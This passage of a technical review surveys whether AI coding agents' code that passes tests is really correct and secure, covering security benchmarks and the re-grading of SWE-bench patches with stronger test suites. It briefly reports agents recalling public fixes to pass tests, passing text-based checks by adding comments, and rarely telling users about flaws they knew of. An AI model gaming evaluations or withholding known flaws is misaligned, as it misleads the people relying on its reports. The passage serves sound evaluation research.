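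In a separate test, the model wrote specifications without having to submit a fix, and three language-model auditors examined them. On average, 56% passed. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was omitting some of the behaviour the bug report required. The functions the specification did cover were usually well specified, but a real fix often involves several functions, and the proof does not cover the ones the model left out.

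Test cases with known answers can expose some faulty specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 added specifications to Dafny programs. For one program, it wrote a weak specification, an overly strong one and a correct one in different attempts, and the verifier accepted the code each time. The test cases revealed which specifications were wrong, because the verifier could not derive the known answers from the faulty ones. In a few other cases, the tests also needed false statements that the verifier should reject.

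## Security flaws in code that passes its tests

Functional tests check that permitted uses work, but security also requires testing that forbidden uses fail, which users often don't mention in their requests. An agent can therefore confirm that every requested feature works and still deliver code that an attacker can exploit.

Rare failures also matter more when they affect security. Random tests usually miss a failure as rare as some of those in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If such a failure exposed customers' data, its rarity would offer little protection, because an attacker can search for the inputs that trigger it and use them repeatedly.

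Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. In certain array assignments, the compiled program has to copy the data before storing the array's length. An older version of the compiler stored the length first, which let a program write outside the array's memory. If someone restored that order today, every functional test in the project would still pass.

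### Four kinds of flaw

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of such flaws that gives each type a number and a description. SQL injection, the flaw in the order example, is CWE-89. Researchers use these numbers to say which weaknesses a benchmark covers. MITRE also publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous types.

Injection happens when a program puts outside input into text that another program interprets, such as an SQL query. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a model has to store a user's value in an HTTP header, a line of information that a web server sends with a page. Because each header takes up one line, a value with a line break in it can add an extra header of the attacker's choosing. Qwen3-Coder-30B stored the value unchecked in all five attempts.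 Its code passed the functional tests, which used ordinary values, but failed the security test.

Missing authorization means the program never checks whether a user is allowed to do what they request. Suppose the shop in the order example repairs its SQL query and then builds a web page that takes the customer's name from the web address. Eve can type Ann's name into the address and see what Ann owes. A test that looks up Ann's order as Ann will pass. To expose the flaw, a test has to log in as Eve, request Ann's order and check that the request is refused. Ong and Vikati (2026) used tests like this on applications that agents had built. For example, a request without a login token had to return a 401 error, and an ordinary user who opened an administrator's page had to get a 403.

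In path traversal, a user escapes from the folder that a program is supposed to serve. The shop might let customers download invoices with this function:

```python
def read_invoice(filename):
    path = "/srv/invoices/" + filename
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The ordinary test requests `march.pdf` and gets the right file. An outside test places a harmless marker file one folder up, requests `../marker.txt` and expects a refusal, but the function returns the file. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested for this flaw with several versions of such paths, including encoded characters, backslashes and absolute paths. A filter that rejects only `../` can miss the others.

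Unsafe memory handling mostly affects C and C++. A C program can reserve space for a 64-character name and then copy in 100 characters. The language doesn't prevent this, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. A test with a short name passes, and even one with a long name may pass if the overwritten memory happens not to matter. Testers therefore often build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops it at the first illegal memory access.

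### Working code and secure code

Several benchmarks run functional tests and security tests on the same code. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write complete backends, the server-side part of web applications. They ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it with exploits written by experts. One task is to build a calculator. A program that passes the user's formula to its language's `eval` function gives correct answers, but it also runs any other code the user types. OpenAI's o1, the best model in *BaxBench* at the time, produced working code for 62% of tasks. The exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

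Scores have improved since. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) ran BaxBench's 28 scenarios three times with different set-ups and no mention of security. Of the 73 programs that worked, 51 (70%) withstood every exploit.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task starts from a feature that a human developer wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description. The hidden security tests come from the developers' repair, and the researchers revised any that only one solution could pass.

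In one task, the agent had to write the password check for the web framework Django. Django is designed to take about as long to reject a login whether or not the account exists. The agent's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. It gave the correct result, but an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. The best agent in the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, solved 57.0% of the tasks but also passed the security tests in only 11.8%.

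The security company Endor Labs has continued the experiment with newer agents and an extended set of tasks. These results come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes:

| Agent program and model | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
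| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

"Secure" here means only that the code passed the tests for one known flaw. Even so, 89 of the 156 working patches by Fable 5.1 had that flaw. Security depends on the agent program as well as the model. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 produced secure code for 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor.

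Agents can also pass these tests by remembering or looking up the original repair, which is public. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Endor Labs searches for such cases and removes them from the score. Endor Labs confirmed 38 cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra. A language model makes the final decision on each suspicious run, so some recalled repairs may still count as successes. Endor Labs has already corrected earlier scores after a closer review.

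In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench), Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks across seven languages. For each vulnerability, an agent has to fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project from a specification that never mentions security. Six models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

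Wu and colleagues found that many of the security tests they started with inspected the text of the code, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comments. Security experts rewrote the tests so that each attacks the running program. Each task's security tests must fail on the vulnerable version of the project and pass on the repaired one.

On LSCBench, about 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was secure, compared with 70% of the working programs in the recent BaxBench runs. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. The tasks in SusVibes and LSCBench come from places in code where people had already made a security mistake, and LSCBench favours repairs that touch many lines in large projects. The scores measure how agents perform at risky points in a program. Ordinary code contains fewer such points, so a smaller share of it should be vulnerable.

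### The flaws that agents avoid and the ones they miss

Wu and colleagues grouped the LSCBench tasks by the kind of defence that each one needs. These are the averages over six models:

| Weakness | Tasks with working and secure code |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 14.6% |
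| Letting a user choose which address the server contacts | 2.4% |
| Revealing data that should stay private | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where the defence comes from. A careful programmer checks array bounds even if nobody has mentioned attackers. But deciding which data a page may reveal, or which addresses a server may contact, requires knowing a policy that the specification doesn't state.

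In one run, Kimi K3 introduced a security flaw that its own tests missed. The agent had to rewrite a Java class that imports archives, and the specification said that each entry should be "parsed as YAML into a mapping". Kimi K3 used the default settings of SnakeYAML, a common library for reading YAML. With those settings, an uploaded file can name Java classes for the program to instantiate, which an attacker can abuse. The agent compiled the project and wrote 27 checks, which exposed a bug in how its code handled corrupt archives. It fixed the bug and extended the checks to 33. The code passed all 33 checks and the benchmark's 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting and passed all the benchmark's tests.

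For most models, attempts that produced secure code took about as many steps as attempts that produced working but vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues conclude that when agents make their code secure, they do so while writing it rather than in a later round of checking.

The surrounding code affects those choices. Sun and colleagues prepared 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. In each pair, an agent had to write the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one task and unsafe in the other. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw did not crash it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time when the similar code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. Across five models, the success rate fell by an average of 35 percentage points.

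In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web backends in a folder that already contained unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing backends lowered the share of new programs that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, probably because the agents could do the task without reading the existing code. Flaws in that code made little difference if they were of a kind that could not occur in the new program.

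Flaws copied from existing code are especially hard to notice because the new code looks and behaves like the rest of the project. This consistency is normally good, and it helps code pass functional tests.

### Scanners, exploit tests and human reviewers

A successful exploit is close to proof that a flaw exists, because the tester can see the leaked record or the crash. A failed exploit is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, since the attacker may need a different input or another flaw may hide the one being tested. In one of the backends that Sun and colleagues built with deliberate flaws, the test for badly protected secrets found nothing because missing authorization had already exposed the same data.

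Exploit tests can also be unfair. Endor Labs leaves some tasks out of its scores because their tests require details that nobody is likely to guess.

Static scanners can examine code without attacking it, including code that no test runs. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) compared a scanner with outside tests and with the models' own judgement. They used four models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model wrote one C program for each of 100 beginners' exercises. The analysis covers 356 programs, from the 89 exercises for which all four models' programs compiled.

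Of these, 201 passed the outside tests. The scanner was Infer, a free tool from Meta that traces how a program uses its memory and variables. It reported 44 vulnerabilities in 28 programs. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that five were false alarms. They did not search the other 328 programs for flaws that Infer had missed, so the study gives no detection rate for Infer.

The models then reviewed all the programs. The question was easier than in a normal review, because the prompt named one type of flaw at a time and described it. After the researchers merged repeats of the same flaw in a program, there were 25 real ones to find:

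| Reviewer | Flaws found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 of 25 | too few warnings to judge |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 of 25 | 0% to 33% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 of 25 | 1% to 13% |
| Gemma 7B | 23 of 25 | 1% to 4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on which model wrote the code. Gemma found nearly all the flaws because it answered yes to most questions. Yu and colleagues found the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms with ChatGPT in 2024.

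The models did much better at repair. When they received Infer's report, which gave the type of flaw and its line, their success rate reached 89%. For programs that had failed an outside test, it reached 59%. A vulnerability counted as repaired if Infer no longer reported it, which is a weaker standard than the code being secure.

Each program went through up to six rounds of repair. More rounds did not always help. Some repairs of incorrect programs introduced new errors that a later round removed, and some attempts to remove a vulnerability left code that no longer compiled. An agent that revises its code repeatedly should therefore rerun the functional tests and the scan after every round and keep the last version that passed both.

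Human reviewers can recognise a breach of a policy that no scanner has a rule for, but they are expensive. Haynes estimates that Fable 5.1's whole run on the benchmark cost $672 in computing. Of its 156 working patches, 67 are secure, but nobody can tell in advance which ones, so a person has to read them all. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that would cost about $7,800. Endor Labs sells tools for this problem, and the half hour is an assumption, but review would cost more than the computing even at five minutes a patch.

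### Asking for security

If agents know how to write secure code but don't think of it, a reminder should help. Wu and colleagues repeated LSCBench with one extra sentence, which asked the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
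| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of working code changed by about three points at most, so the reminder had almost no downside for three of the models. Yet most of their code was still insecure. They reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and loading stored data, but scored very low on protecting private data and restricting the addresses a server may contact. The agents in Endor Labs' table were also told to follow good security practice.

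Reminders do not eliminate the influence of bad examples either. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, a general security hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% when the similar code was safe, and from 42% to 68% when it was unsafe. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code also narrowed the gap between safe and unsafe examples for every model, but did not close it. In the backend tasks, compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, that warning reduced both the harm from bad examples and the benefit of good ones.

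More specific advice can work better if it is relevant to the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared guidance based on an analysis of each task's risks with guidance about a randomly chosen weakness. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote C++ code, 94% of it was rated safe with the relevant guidance and 14% with the random guidance.

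Agents struggle to identify the relevant weakness because the request describes a feature and not an attack. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it started each SusVibes task. It picked about seven per task but often missed the relevant one. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. Even when the researchers told the agent the right type of weakness, only 15.1% of its solutions were secure. These results are from 2025, and newer models respond much more strongly to reminders.

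Security advice can still break features. In the recent BaxBench runs, when agents received security requirements from a database, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 70% to 84%. But the number of working programs fell from 73 to 58, so the number that were both working and secure went from 51 to 49. With a prompt written to match the benchmark's exploits, the number that were both working and secure rose to 58.

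Al Mamun and Uddin saw the same thing in the header task. When Qwen3-Coder-30B received descriptions of related weaknesses, its code blocked line breaks but, in four of five attempts, also rejected valid input. One version accepted only one language code, although browsers normally send a list of languages.

Their own system, SecGent, is designed to prevent this. Before any code exists, a model reads the task and the relevant CWE entries and writes a functional test and a security test. The system then keeps a repair only if it improves the result on one test without worsening the other. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1% of solutions to a set of short tasks both worked and were secure. Most of the gain from the repairs came from restoring broken features. The same model writes the tests and the code, so the tests can share the code's mistakes, but the CWE entries supply attacks that the task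 alone would not suggest.

### Reviewing finished code for flaws

Sun and colleagues also tested whether agents could recognise the flaws they had just written. They took the vulnerable solutions to the C and C++ tasks, continued the same conversation, and asked the agent whether its code contained any bugs. An answer counted only if it described the specific flaw:

| Model | Named the flaw when asked |
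|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% |

Unless asked, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Opus 5.5 warned the user in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 never did. When the researchers asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code in the project about three quarters of the time. This explanation agrees with the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result, though a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

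These figures look far better than the near-chance results in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment. But Sun and colleagues asked only about code that had a flaw, so they could not measure false alarms, and asking a model about bugs encourages it to name some. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct submissions. The tasks also differ, because an unchecked array bound is a well-known mistake that a reviewer can see in the code, whereas many of the errors in Cuadron and Gupta's chains involved what the request required.

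A review by a different model might catch more flaws. On LSCBench, at least one of the six models produced working and secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to have one model review another's work. Choosing among the six solutions could succeed on at most 198 tasks, and only if the reviewer always recognised which solution was working and secure.

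Sun and colleagues note from earlier benchmarks that models have also become better at finding vulnerabilities when that is their whole task. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good at this as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

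Finding security flaws is a different task from avoiding them. An audit succeeds if it finds one serious flaw in millions of lines of code, even if most of its attempts fail. An agent that writes a new feature has to avoid every flaw, usually in one attempt. The auditor can also confirm a suspected flaw by building an input that crashes the program or makes it read a forbidden file.

A missing check probably explains a large part of the failures involving memory errors, injection and path traversal. Capable models usually know these flaws, and adding one sentence to the request roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code. An agent could also attack its own program and learn from the result, because whether the program crashes or leaks a marker file does not depend on how the agent interpreted the request. Ability still matters, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from the same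 sentence and the stronger models still left many flaws.

Authorization and private data are different because the agent may not know the rules. It can't tell from the order function whether a shop assistant may see what Ann owes, and if it guesses, it will write the same guess into its security test. Stating the rules helps, but agents still miss some of them. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's tests, reports that agents using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 met about 84% of the security requirements stated in the request, though that figure comes from only 12 sessions.

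## Re-grading accepted code with stronger external test suites

Security tests expose flaws in code that has already passed its functional tests. Researchers look for ordinary logic errors the same way. They collect code that one test suite accepted, run more tests on it, and count how much of it fails. The code stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the tests.

The result measures how much the first suite missed. In most of these studies, developers wrote the first suite and the model never saw it, so that suite was external too. But a suite with too few tests has much the same gaps whoever wrote it. If developers' tests miss a bug because they use only two inputs, an agent's tests with the same two inputs will miss it too. Self-written tests are probably worse, because they can also repeat the agent's misreading of the task.

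### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a method they called EvalPlus to raise the average number of tests for HumanEval's 164 short Python problems from 9.6 to 764.1 per problem. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and asked for about 30 difficult inputs. A program then produced up to 1,000 variations, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The reference solution computed the expected results.

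One problem asks for the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. The original tests used numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happened to come out in order. With 6, 8 and 1, the program puts the 8 first.

The table converts some of the published scores into numbers of problems. Its last column treats every solution that failed the enlarged suite as wrong.

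| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed the enlarged suite | Passing solutions overturned | Wrong solutions that the original tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 73% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 19% | 92% |

As Iyengar also found, the tests caught a smaller share of the stronger models' errors.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues found that about 16 well-chosen tests per problem lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 78.0%, close to the 76.2% from the full suite. Selecting tests that had caught other models' wrong programs lowered the score to 78.7%, but selecting tests for branch coverage lowered it only to 86.0%.

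Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. They corrected these solutions first, because otherwise some of their new tests would have rejected correct programs.

### SWE-bench and the tests its developers wrote

Most later re-grading uses SWE-bench, whose 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the project as it was before the fix. It does not see the developers' fix, called the reference patch, or the tests that grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. The others pass with or without the reference patch and check that the agent's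 patch breaks nothing else. A patch solves the task if it passes both groups.

SWE-bench Lite contains 300 of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software developers reviewed a larger set for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

The projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own fix. They had little reason to consider which wrong fixes would also pass.

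In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write more tests and ran them on the reference patches and on agents' patches that had already passed the developers' tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case. In one task, a plotting function had to handle missing data. The developers' test used data with gaps in both columns. An agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only one column had a gap.

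The researchers found 23 Lite tasks with insufficient tests, and 170 of the 599 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong (28.4%). Verified had 26 such tasks, and 92 of their 584 accepted patches were wrong (15.7%). These percentages apply only to tasks already known to be under-tested, so they greatly overstate the problem for each benchmark as a whole. The top agent on Verified lost 7 of its 275 accepted patches (2.5%), which lowered its score from 55.0% to 53.6%.

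SWE-bench's grading software also had faults. It reads test results from the text a test run prints, and its parser often misread entries that spanned several lines. In one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the parser, without adding tests, led to the rejection of 64 previously accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

### Writing wrong patches to find missing tests

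A later project with the same first author found far more gaps. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, re-graded 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5 to build the new tests in four steps:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
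2. Program slicing identifies the code that affects the fix or depends on it. A tool starts from the changed lines and traces variables and conditions in both directions within the same function or class. If the tests never run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.
3. The model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the developers' tests. Three model judges vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch.
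4. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a patch that behaves like the reference fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task concerned a file format in which the word NO, in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. A wrong patch from the third step accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the developers' tests, which used only the first two.

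The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Tests from the first step alone rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. Adding slicing raised this to 198 tasks, and adding the wrong patches raised it to 251, so looking for specific mistakes helped much more than running more of the relevant code.

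Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. For one of the patches, an agent had to correct a "save as new" button in Django that should appear for users who can add records. The agent's version also required permission to change records, and no developer test used an account that could add records but not change them.

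The original tests were no better on harder tasks. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger code changes and several programming languages, the new tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### A patch that fixed one of two functions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, give an example from Django in which a patch fixes one function and breaks another. Django's `escape()` replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes. The issue asked for a change in the format of its output, which affected the code for an apostrophe. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to reverse these codes first. This is a simplified version of the mistake:

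```python
def escape(text):
    text = text.replace("&", "&amp;")
    return text.replace("'", "&#x27;")    # previously "&#39;"

def unescape(text):                       # urlize() needs this step
    text = text.replace("&#39;", "'")     # still looks for the old code
    return text.replace("&amp;", "&")
```

Two tests show the difference between checking one function and checking both:

```python
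def test_escape():
    assert escape("it's") == "it&#x27;s"

def test_address_survives():
    assert unescape(escape("/o'neil")) == "/o'neil"
```

The first test passes. The second fails because `unescape()` still searches for the old code, so the address keeps `&#x27;` instead of an apostrophe. The reference patch updated both functions, but the coding agent Trae changed only `escape()`. Its patch passed the developers' tests because they checked only the output of `escape()`.

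Li and colleagues found this gap without looking at Trae's patch. Their tool, Probe, altered the part of the reference patch that deals with `urlize()` and ran the developers' tests, which still passed. A model then wrote a test that the reference patch passes and the altered version fails, and Trae's patch also fails that test.

For 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered patch passed all the developers' tests. In a sample of 77 tasks, the most common reason was that the tests covered too few inputs. In one scikit-learn task, for instance, the fix had to round a number instead of cutting off its decimals, but the original test inputs gave the same result either way. Probe produced usable new tests for 211 tasks, and the scores of ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

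### The same tasks, from 3% to 32%

The largest drop in score comes from *SWE-Proof*, in which Ma and colleagues re-graded patches written by Claude Opus 4.8. A model wrote tests to find any input on which an accepted patch behaved differently from the reference patch. It found such an input for 134 of the 425 accepted patches, and the score fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

All of these results concern the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

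| Source of the added tests | Accepted patches | Rejected by the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, rerun by Li and colleagues with a newer model | about 3,850 | 129 (3%) |
| Probe, on the same patches | about 3,850 | 329 (9%) |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 tasks that had over-strict tests | 11,041 | 1,683 (15%) |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests revised | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) |
| *SWE-Proof*, one model | 425 | 134 (32%) |

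The agents differ between studies, but much of the spread in results probably comes from how thoroughly each method searched for errors and what it counted as one. UTBoost and Probe had only 14 rejected patches in common, so each missed most of what the other found. *SWE-Proof* uses the loosest definition of an error, counting any difference from the reference patch even if the issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right.

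### Tests that reject correct code

A test based on the reference patch can require something that the issue doesn't specify. In one SWE-ABS task, pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and one of the new tests required this limit. A patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks (10.6%) had tests tied to the reference patch in this way. They revised those tests before producing the final results. This share of tasks doesn't show how many correct patches the revised tests still reject.

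Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. Yu and colleagues count 25 Django patches as wrong because they don't convert a database password to text, so a password stored as a number fails. The reference patch converts it, but the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention the conversion. A maintainer might well accept those patches.

To guard against over-strict tests, Probe rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discards tests that fail on the rewritten version. Together with screening by a model, this removed 23% of the candidate tests. But rewriting can't expose a test like the one for 42 characters, because every rewritten version still has the limit. Li and colleagues therefore examined 66 rejected patches by hand and judged all of them wrong, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere.

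The developers' original tests can be over-strict too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed immediately.
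- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failure. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside its sample.

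Over-strict tests also favor a model that remembers the reference patch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not. The model mentioned this parameter in its reasoning and correctly recalled the Django version that had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests are too strict, while others barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose weak tests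 as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are weak, or because it guessed or remembered a detail that the task left out.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Re-grading starts from patches that passed, so it can only find tests that were too lenient. OpenAI's audit of Verified mostly found tests that were too strict, because it started from tasks that a model often failed. We can't tell from either method which kind of error is more common.

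*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 33 studies and audits with evidence on both kinds. One of the most useful, PatchDiff, re-graded 877 accepted patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed when run against all the developers' tests instead of only the ones the benchmark uses. Generated tests found 260 patches (29.6%) that behaved differently from the reference patch, including 45 of those 68.

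The PatchDiff researchers then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the requirements were not clear enough. Li and colleagues nevertheless cite 29.6% as the share of patches that are "behaviorally incorrect".

Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. In another study that Wu and colleagues include, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each patch. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches.

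Well-supported estimates are therefore that around 8% or 9% of the patches SWE-bench Verified accepts are wrong. PatchDiff's 7.8% comes from tests that the projects' own developers wrote, and a manual check of Probe's 9% found almost no false alarms. Both methods certainly miss some errors, so the true share is probably higher. Estimates of 20% to 30% may be right, but they rely more on treating the reference patch's behaviour as a requirement.

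### When a model wrote the first suite

Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment that is closer to self-verification, because the first suite was model-written. Two models wrote patches for 449 tasks. A separate tool generated tests for the same tasks, and the benchmark's hidden tests then re-graded the patches that passed. The models also had a chance to revise their patches using the generated tests:

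| Model and version | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first patches | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

After revision, each model had 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only 8 or 9 more that also passed the hidden tests. Revision helped a little but also produced more wrong patches that passed the generated tests. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

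*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well model-written tests separate right from wrong patches, using 619 tasks with an average of about 133 patches each. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch for 59.29% of the tasks, but its tests judged every patch correctly for only 9.21%.

The second standard is very strict, since one mistake among more than a hundred patches counts as failure. *SWEPatchTest* also left out tasks whose bug the models' tests consistently reproduced. But an agent whose test fails before a fix and passes afterwards has met only the first standard, and many wrong fixes can also make the test pass.

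### How to report a detection rate

A test suite's detection rate depends on how many wrong solutions it caught as well as how many it missed, so researchers can't calculate it only from the share of accepted code that a stronger suite rejects. The top agent in the SWE-ABS study, for example, failed the original tests on 106 of the 500 tasks and the new tests on another 83. If every rejection was justified, the original tests detected 106 of 189 wrong patches, or 56%.

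Not every rejection is justified, and the new tests miss errors too. Suppose that a share w of the accepted patches is wrong. If the stronger suite has a detection rate of d and a correct-pass rate of c, the share it rejects is:

r = dw + (1 − c)(1 − w)

SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of previously accepted patches (r = 0.198). If its tests detect 80% of wrong patches and never reject a correct one, about 25% of the accepted patches are wrong. If the tests also reject 10% of correct patches, 14% are wrong. The published counts are consistent with both estimates.

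A reader therefore needs more than the headline percentage. Wu and colleagues propose a detailed reporting protocol, and its main points can be applied to SWE-ABS:

| What to report | In the SWE-ABS study |
|---|---|
| Both suites and the source of their expected results | Developers' tests, then tests by GPT-5 that the reference patch had to pass |
| The population and how the researchers chose it | 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025 |
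| False alarms, measured on correct solutions that differ from the reference | Over-strict tests found in 53 tasks and revised, with no rate for correct patches afterwards |
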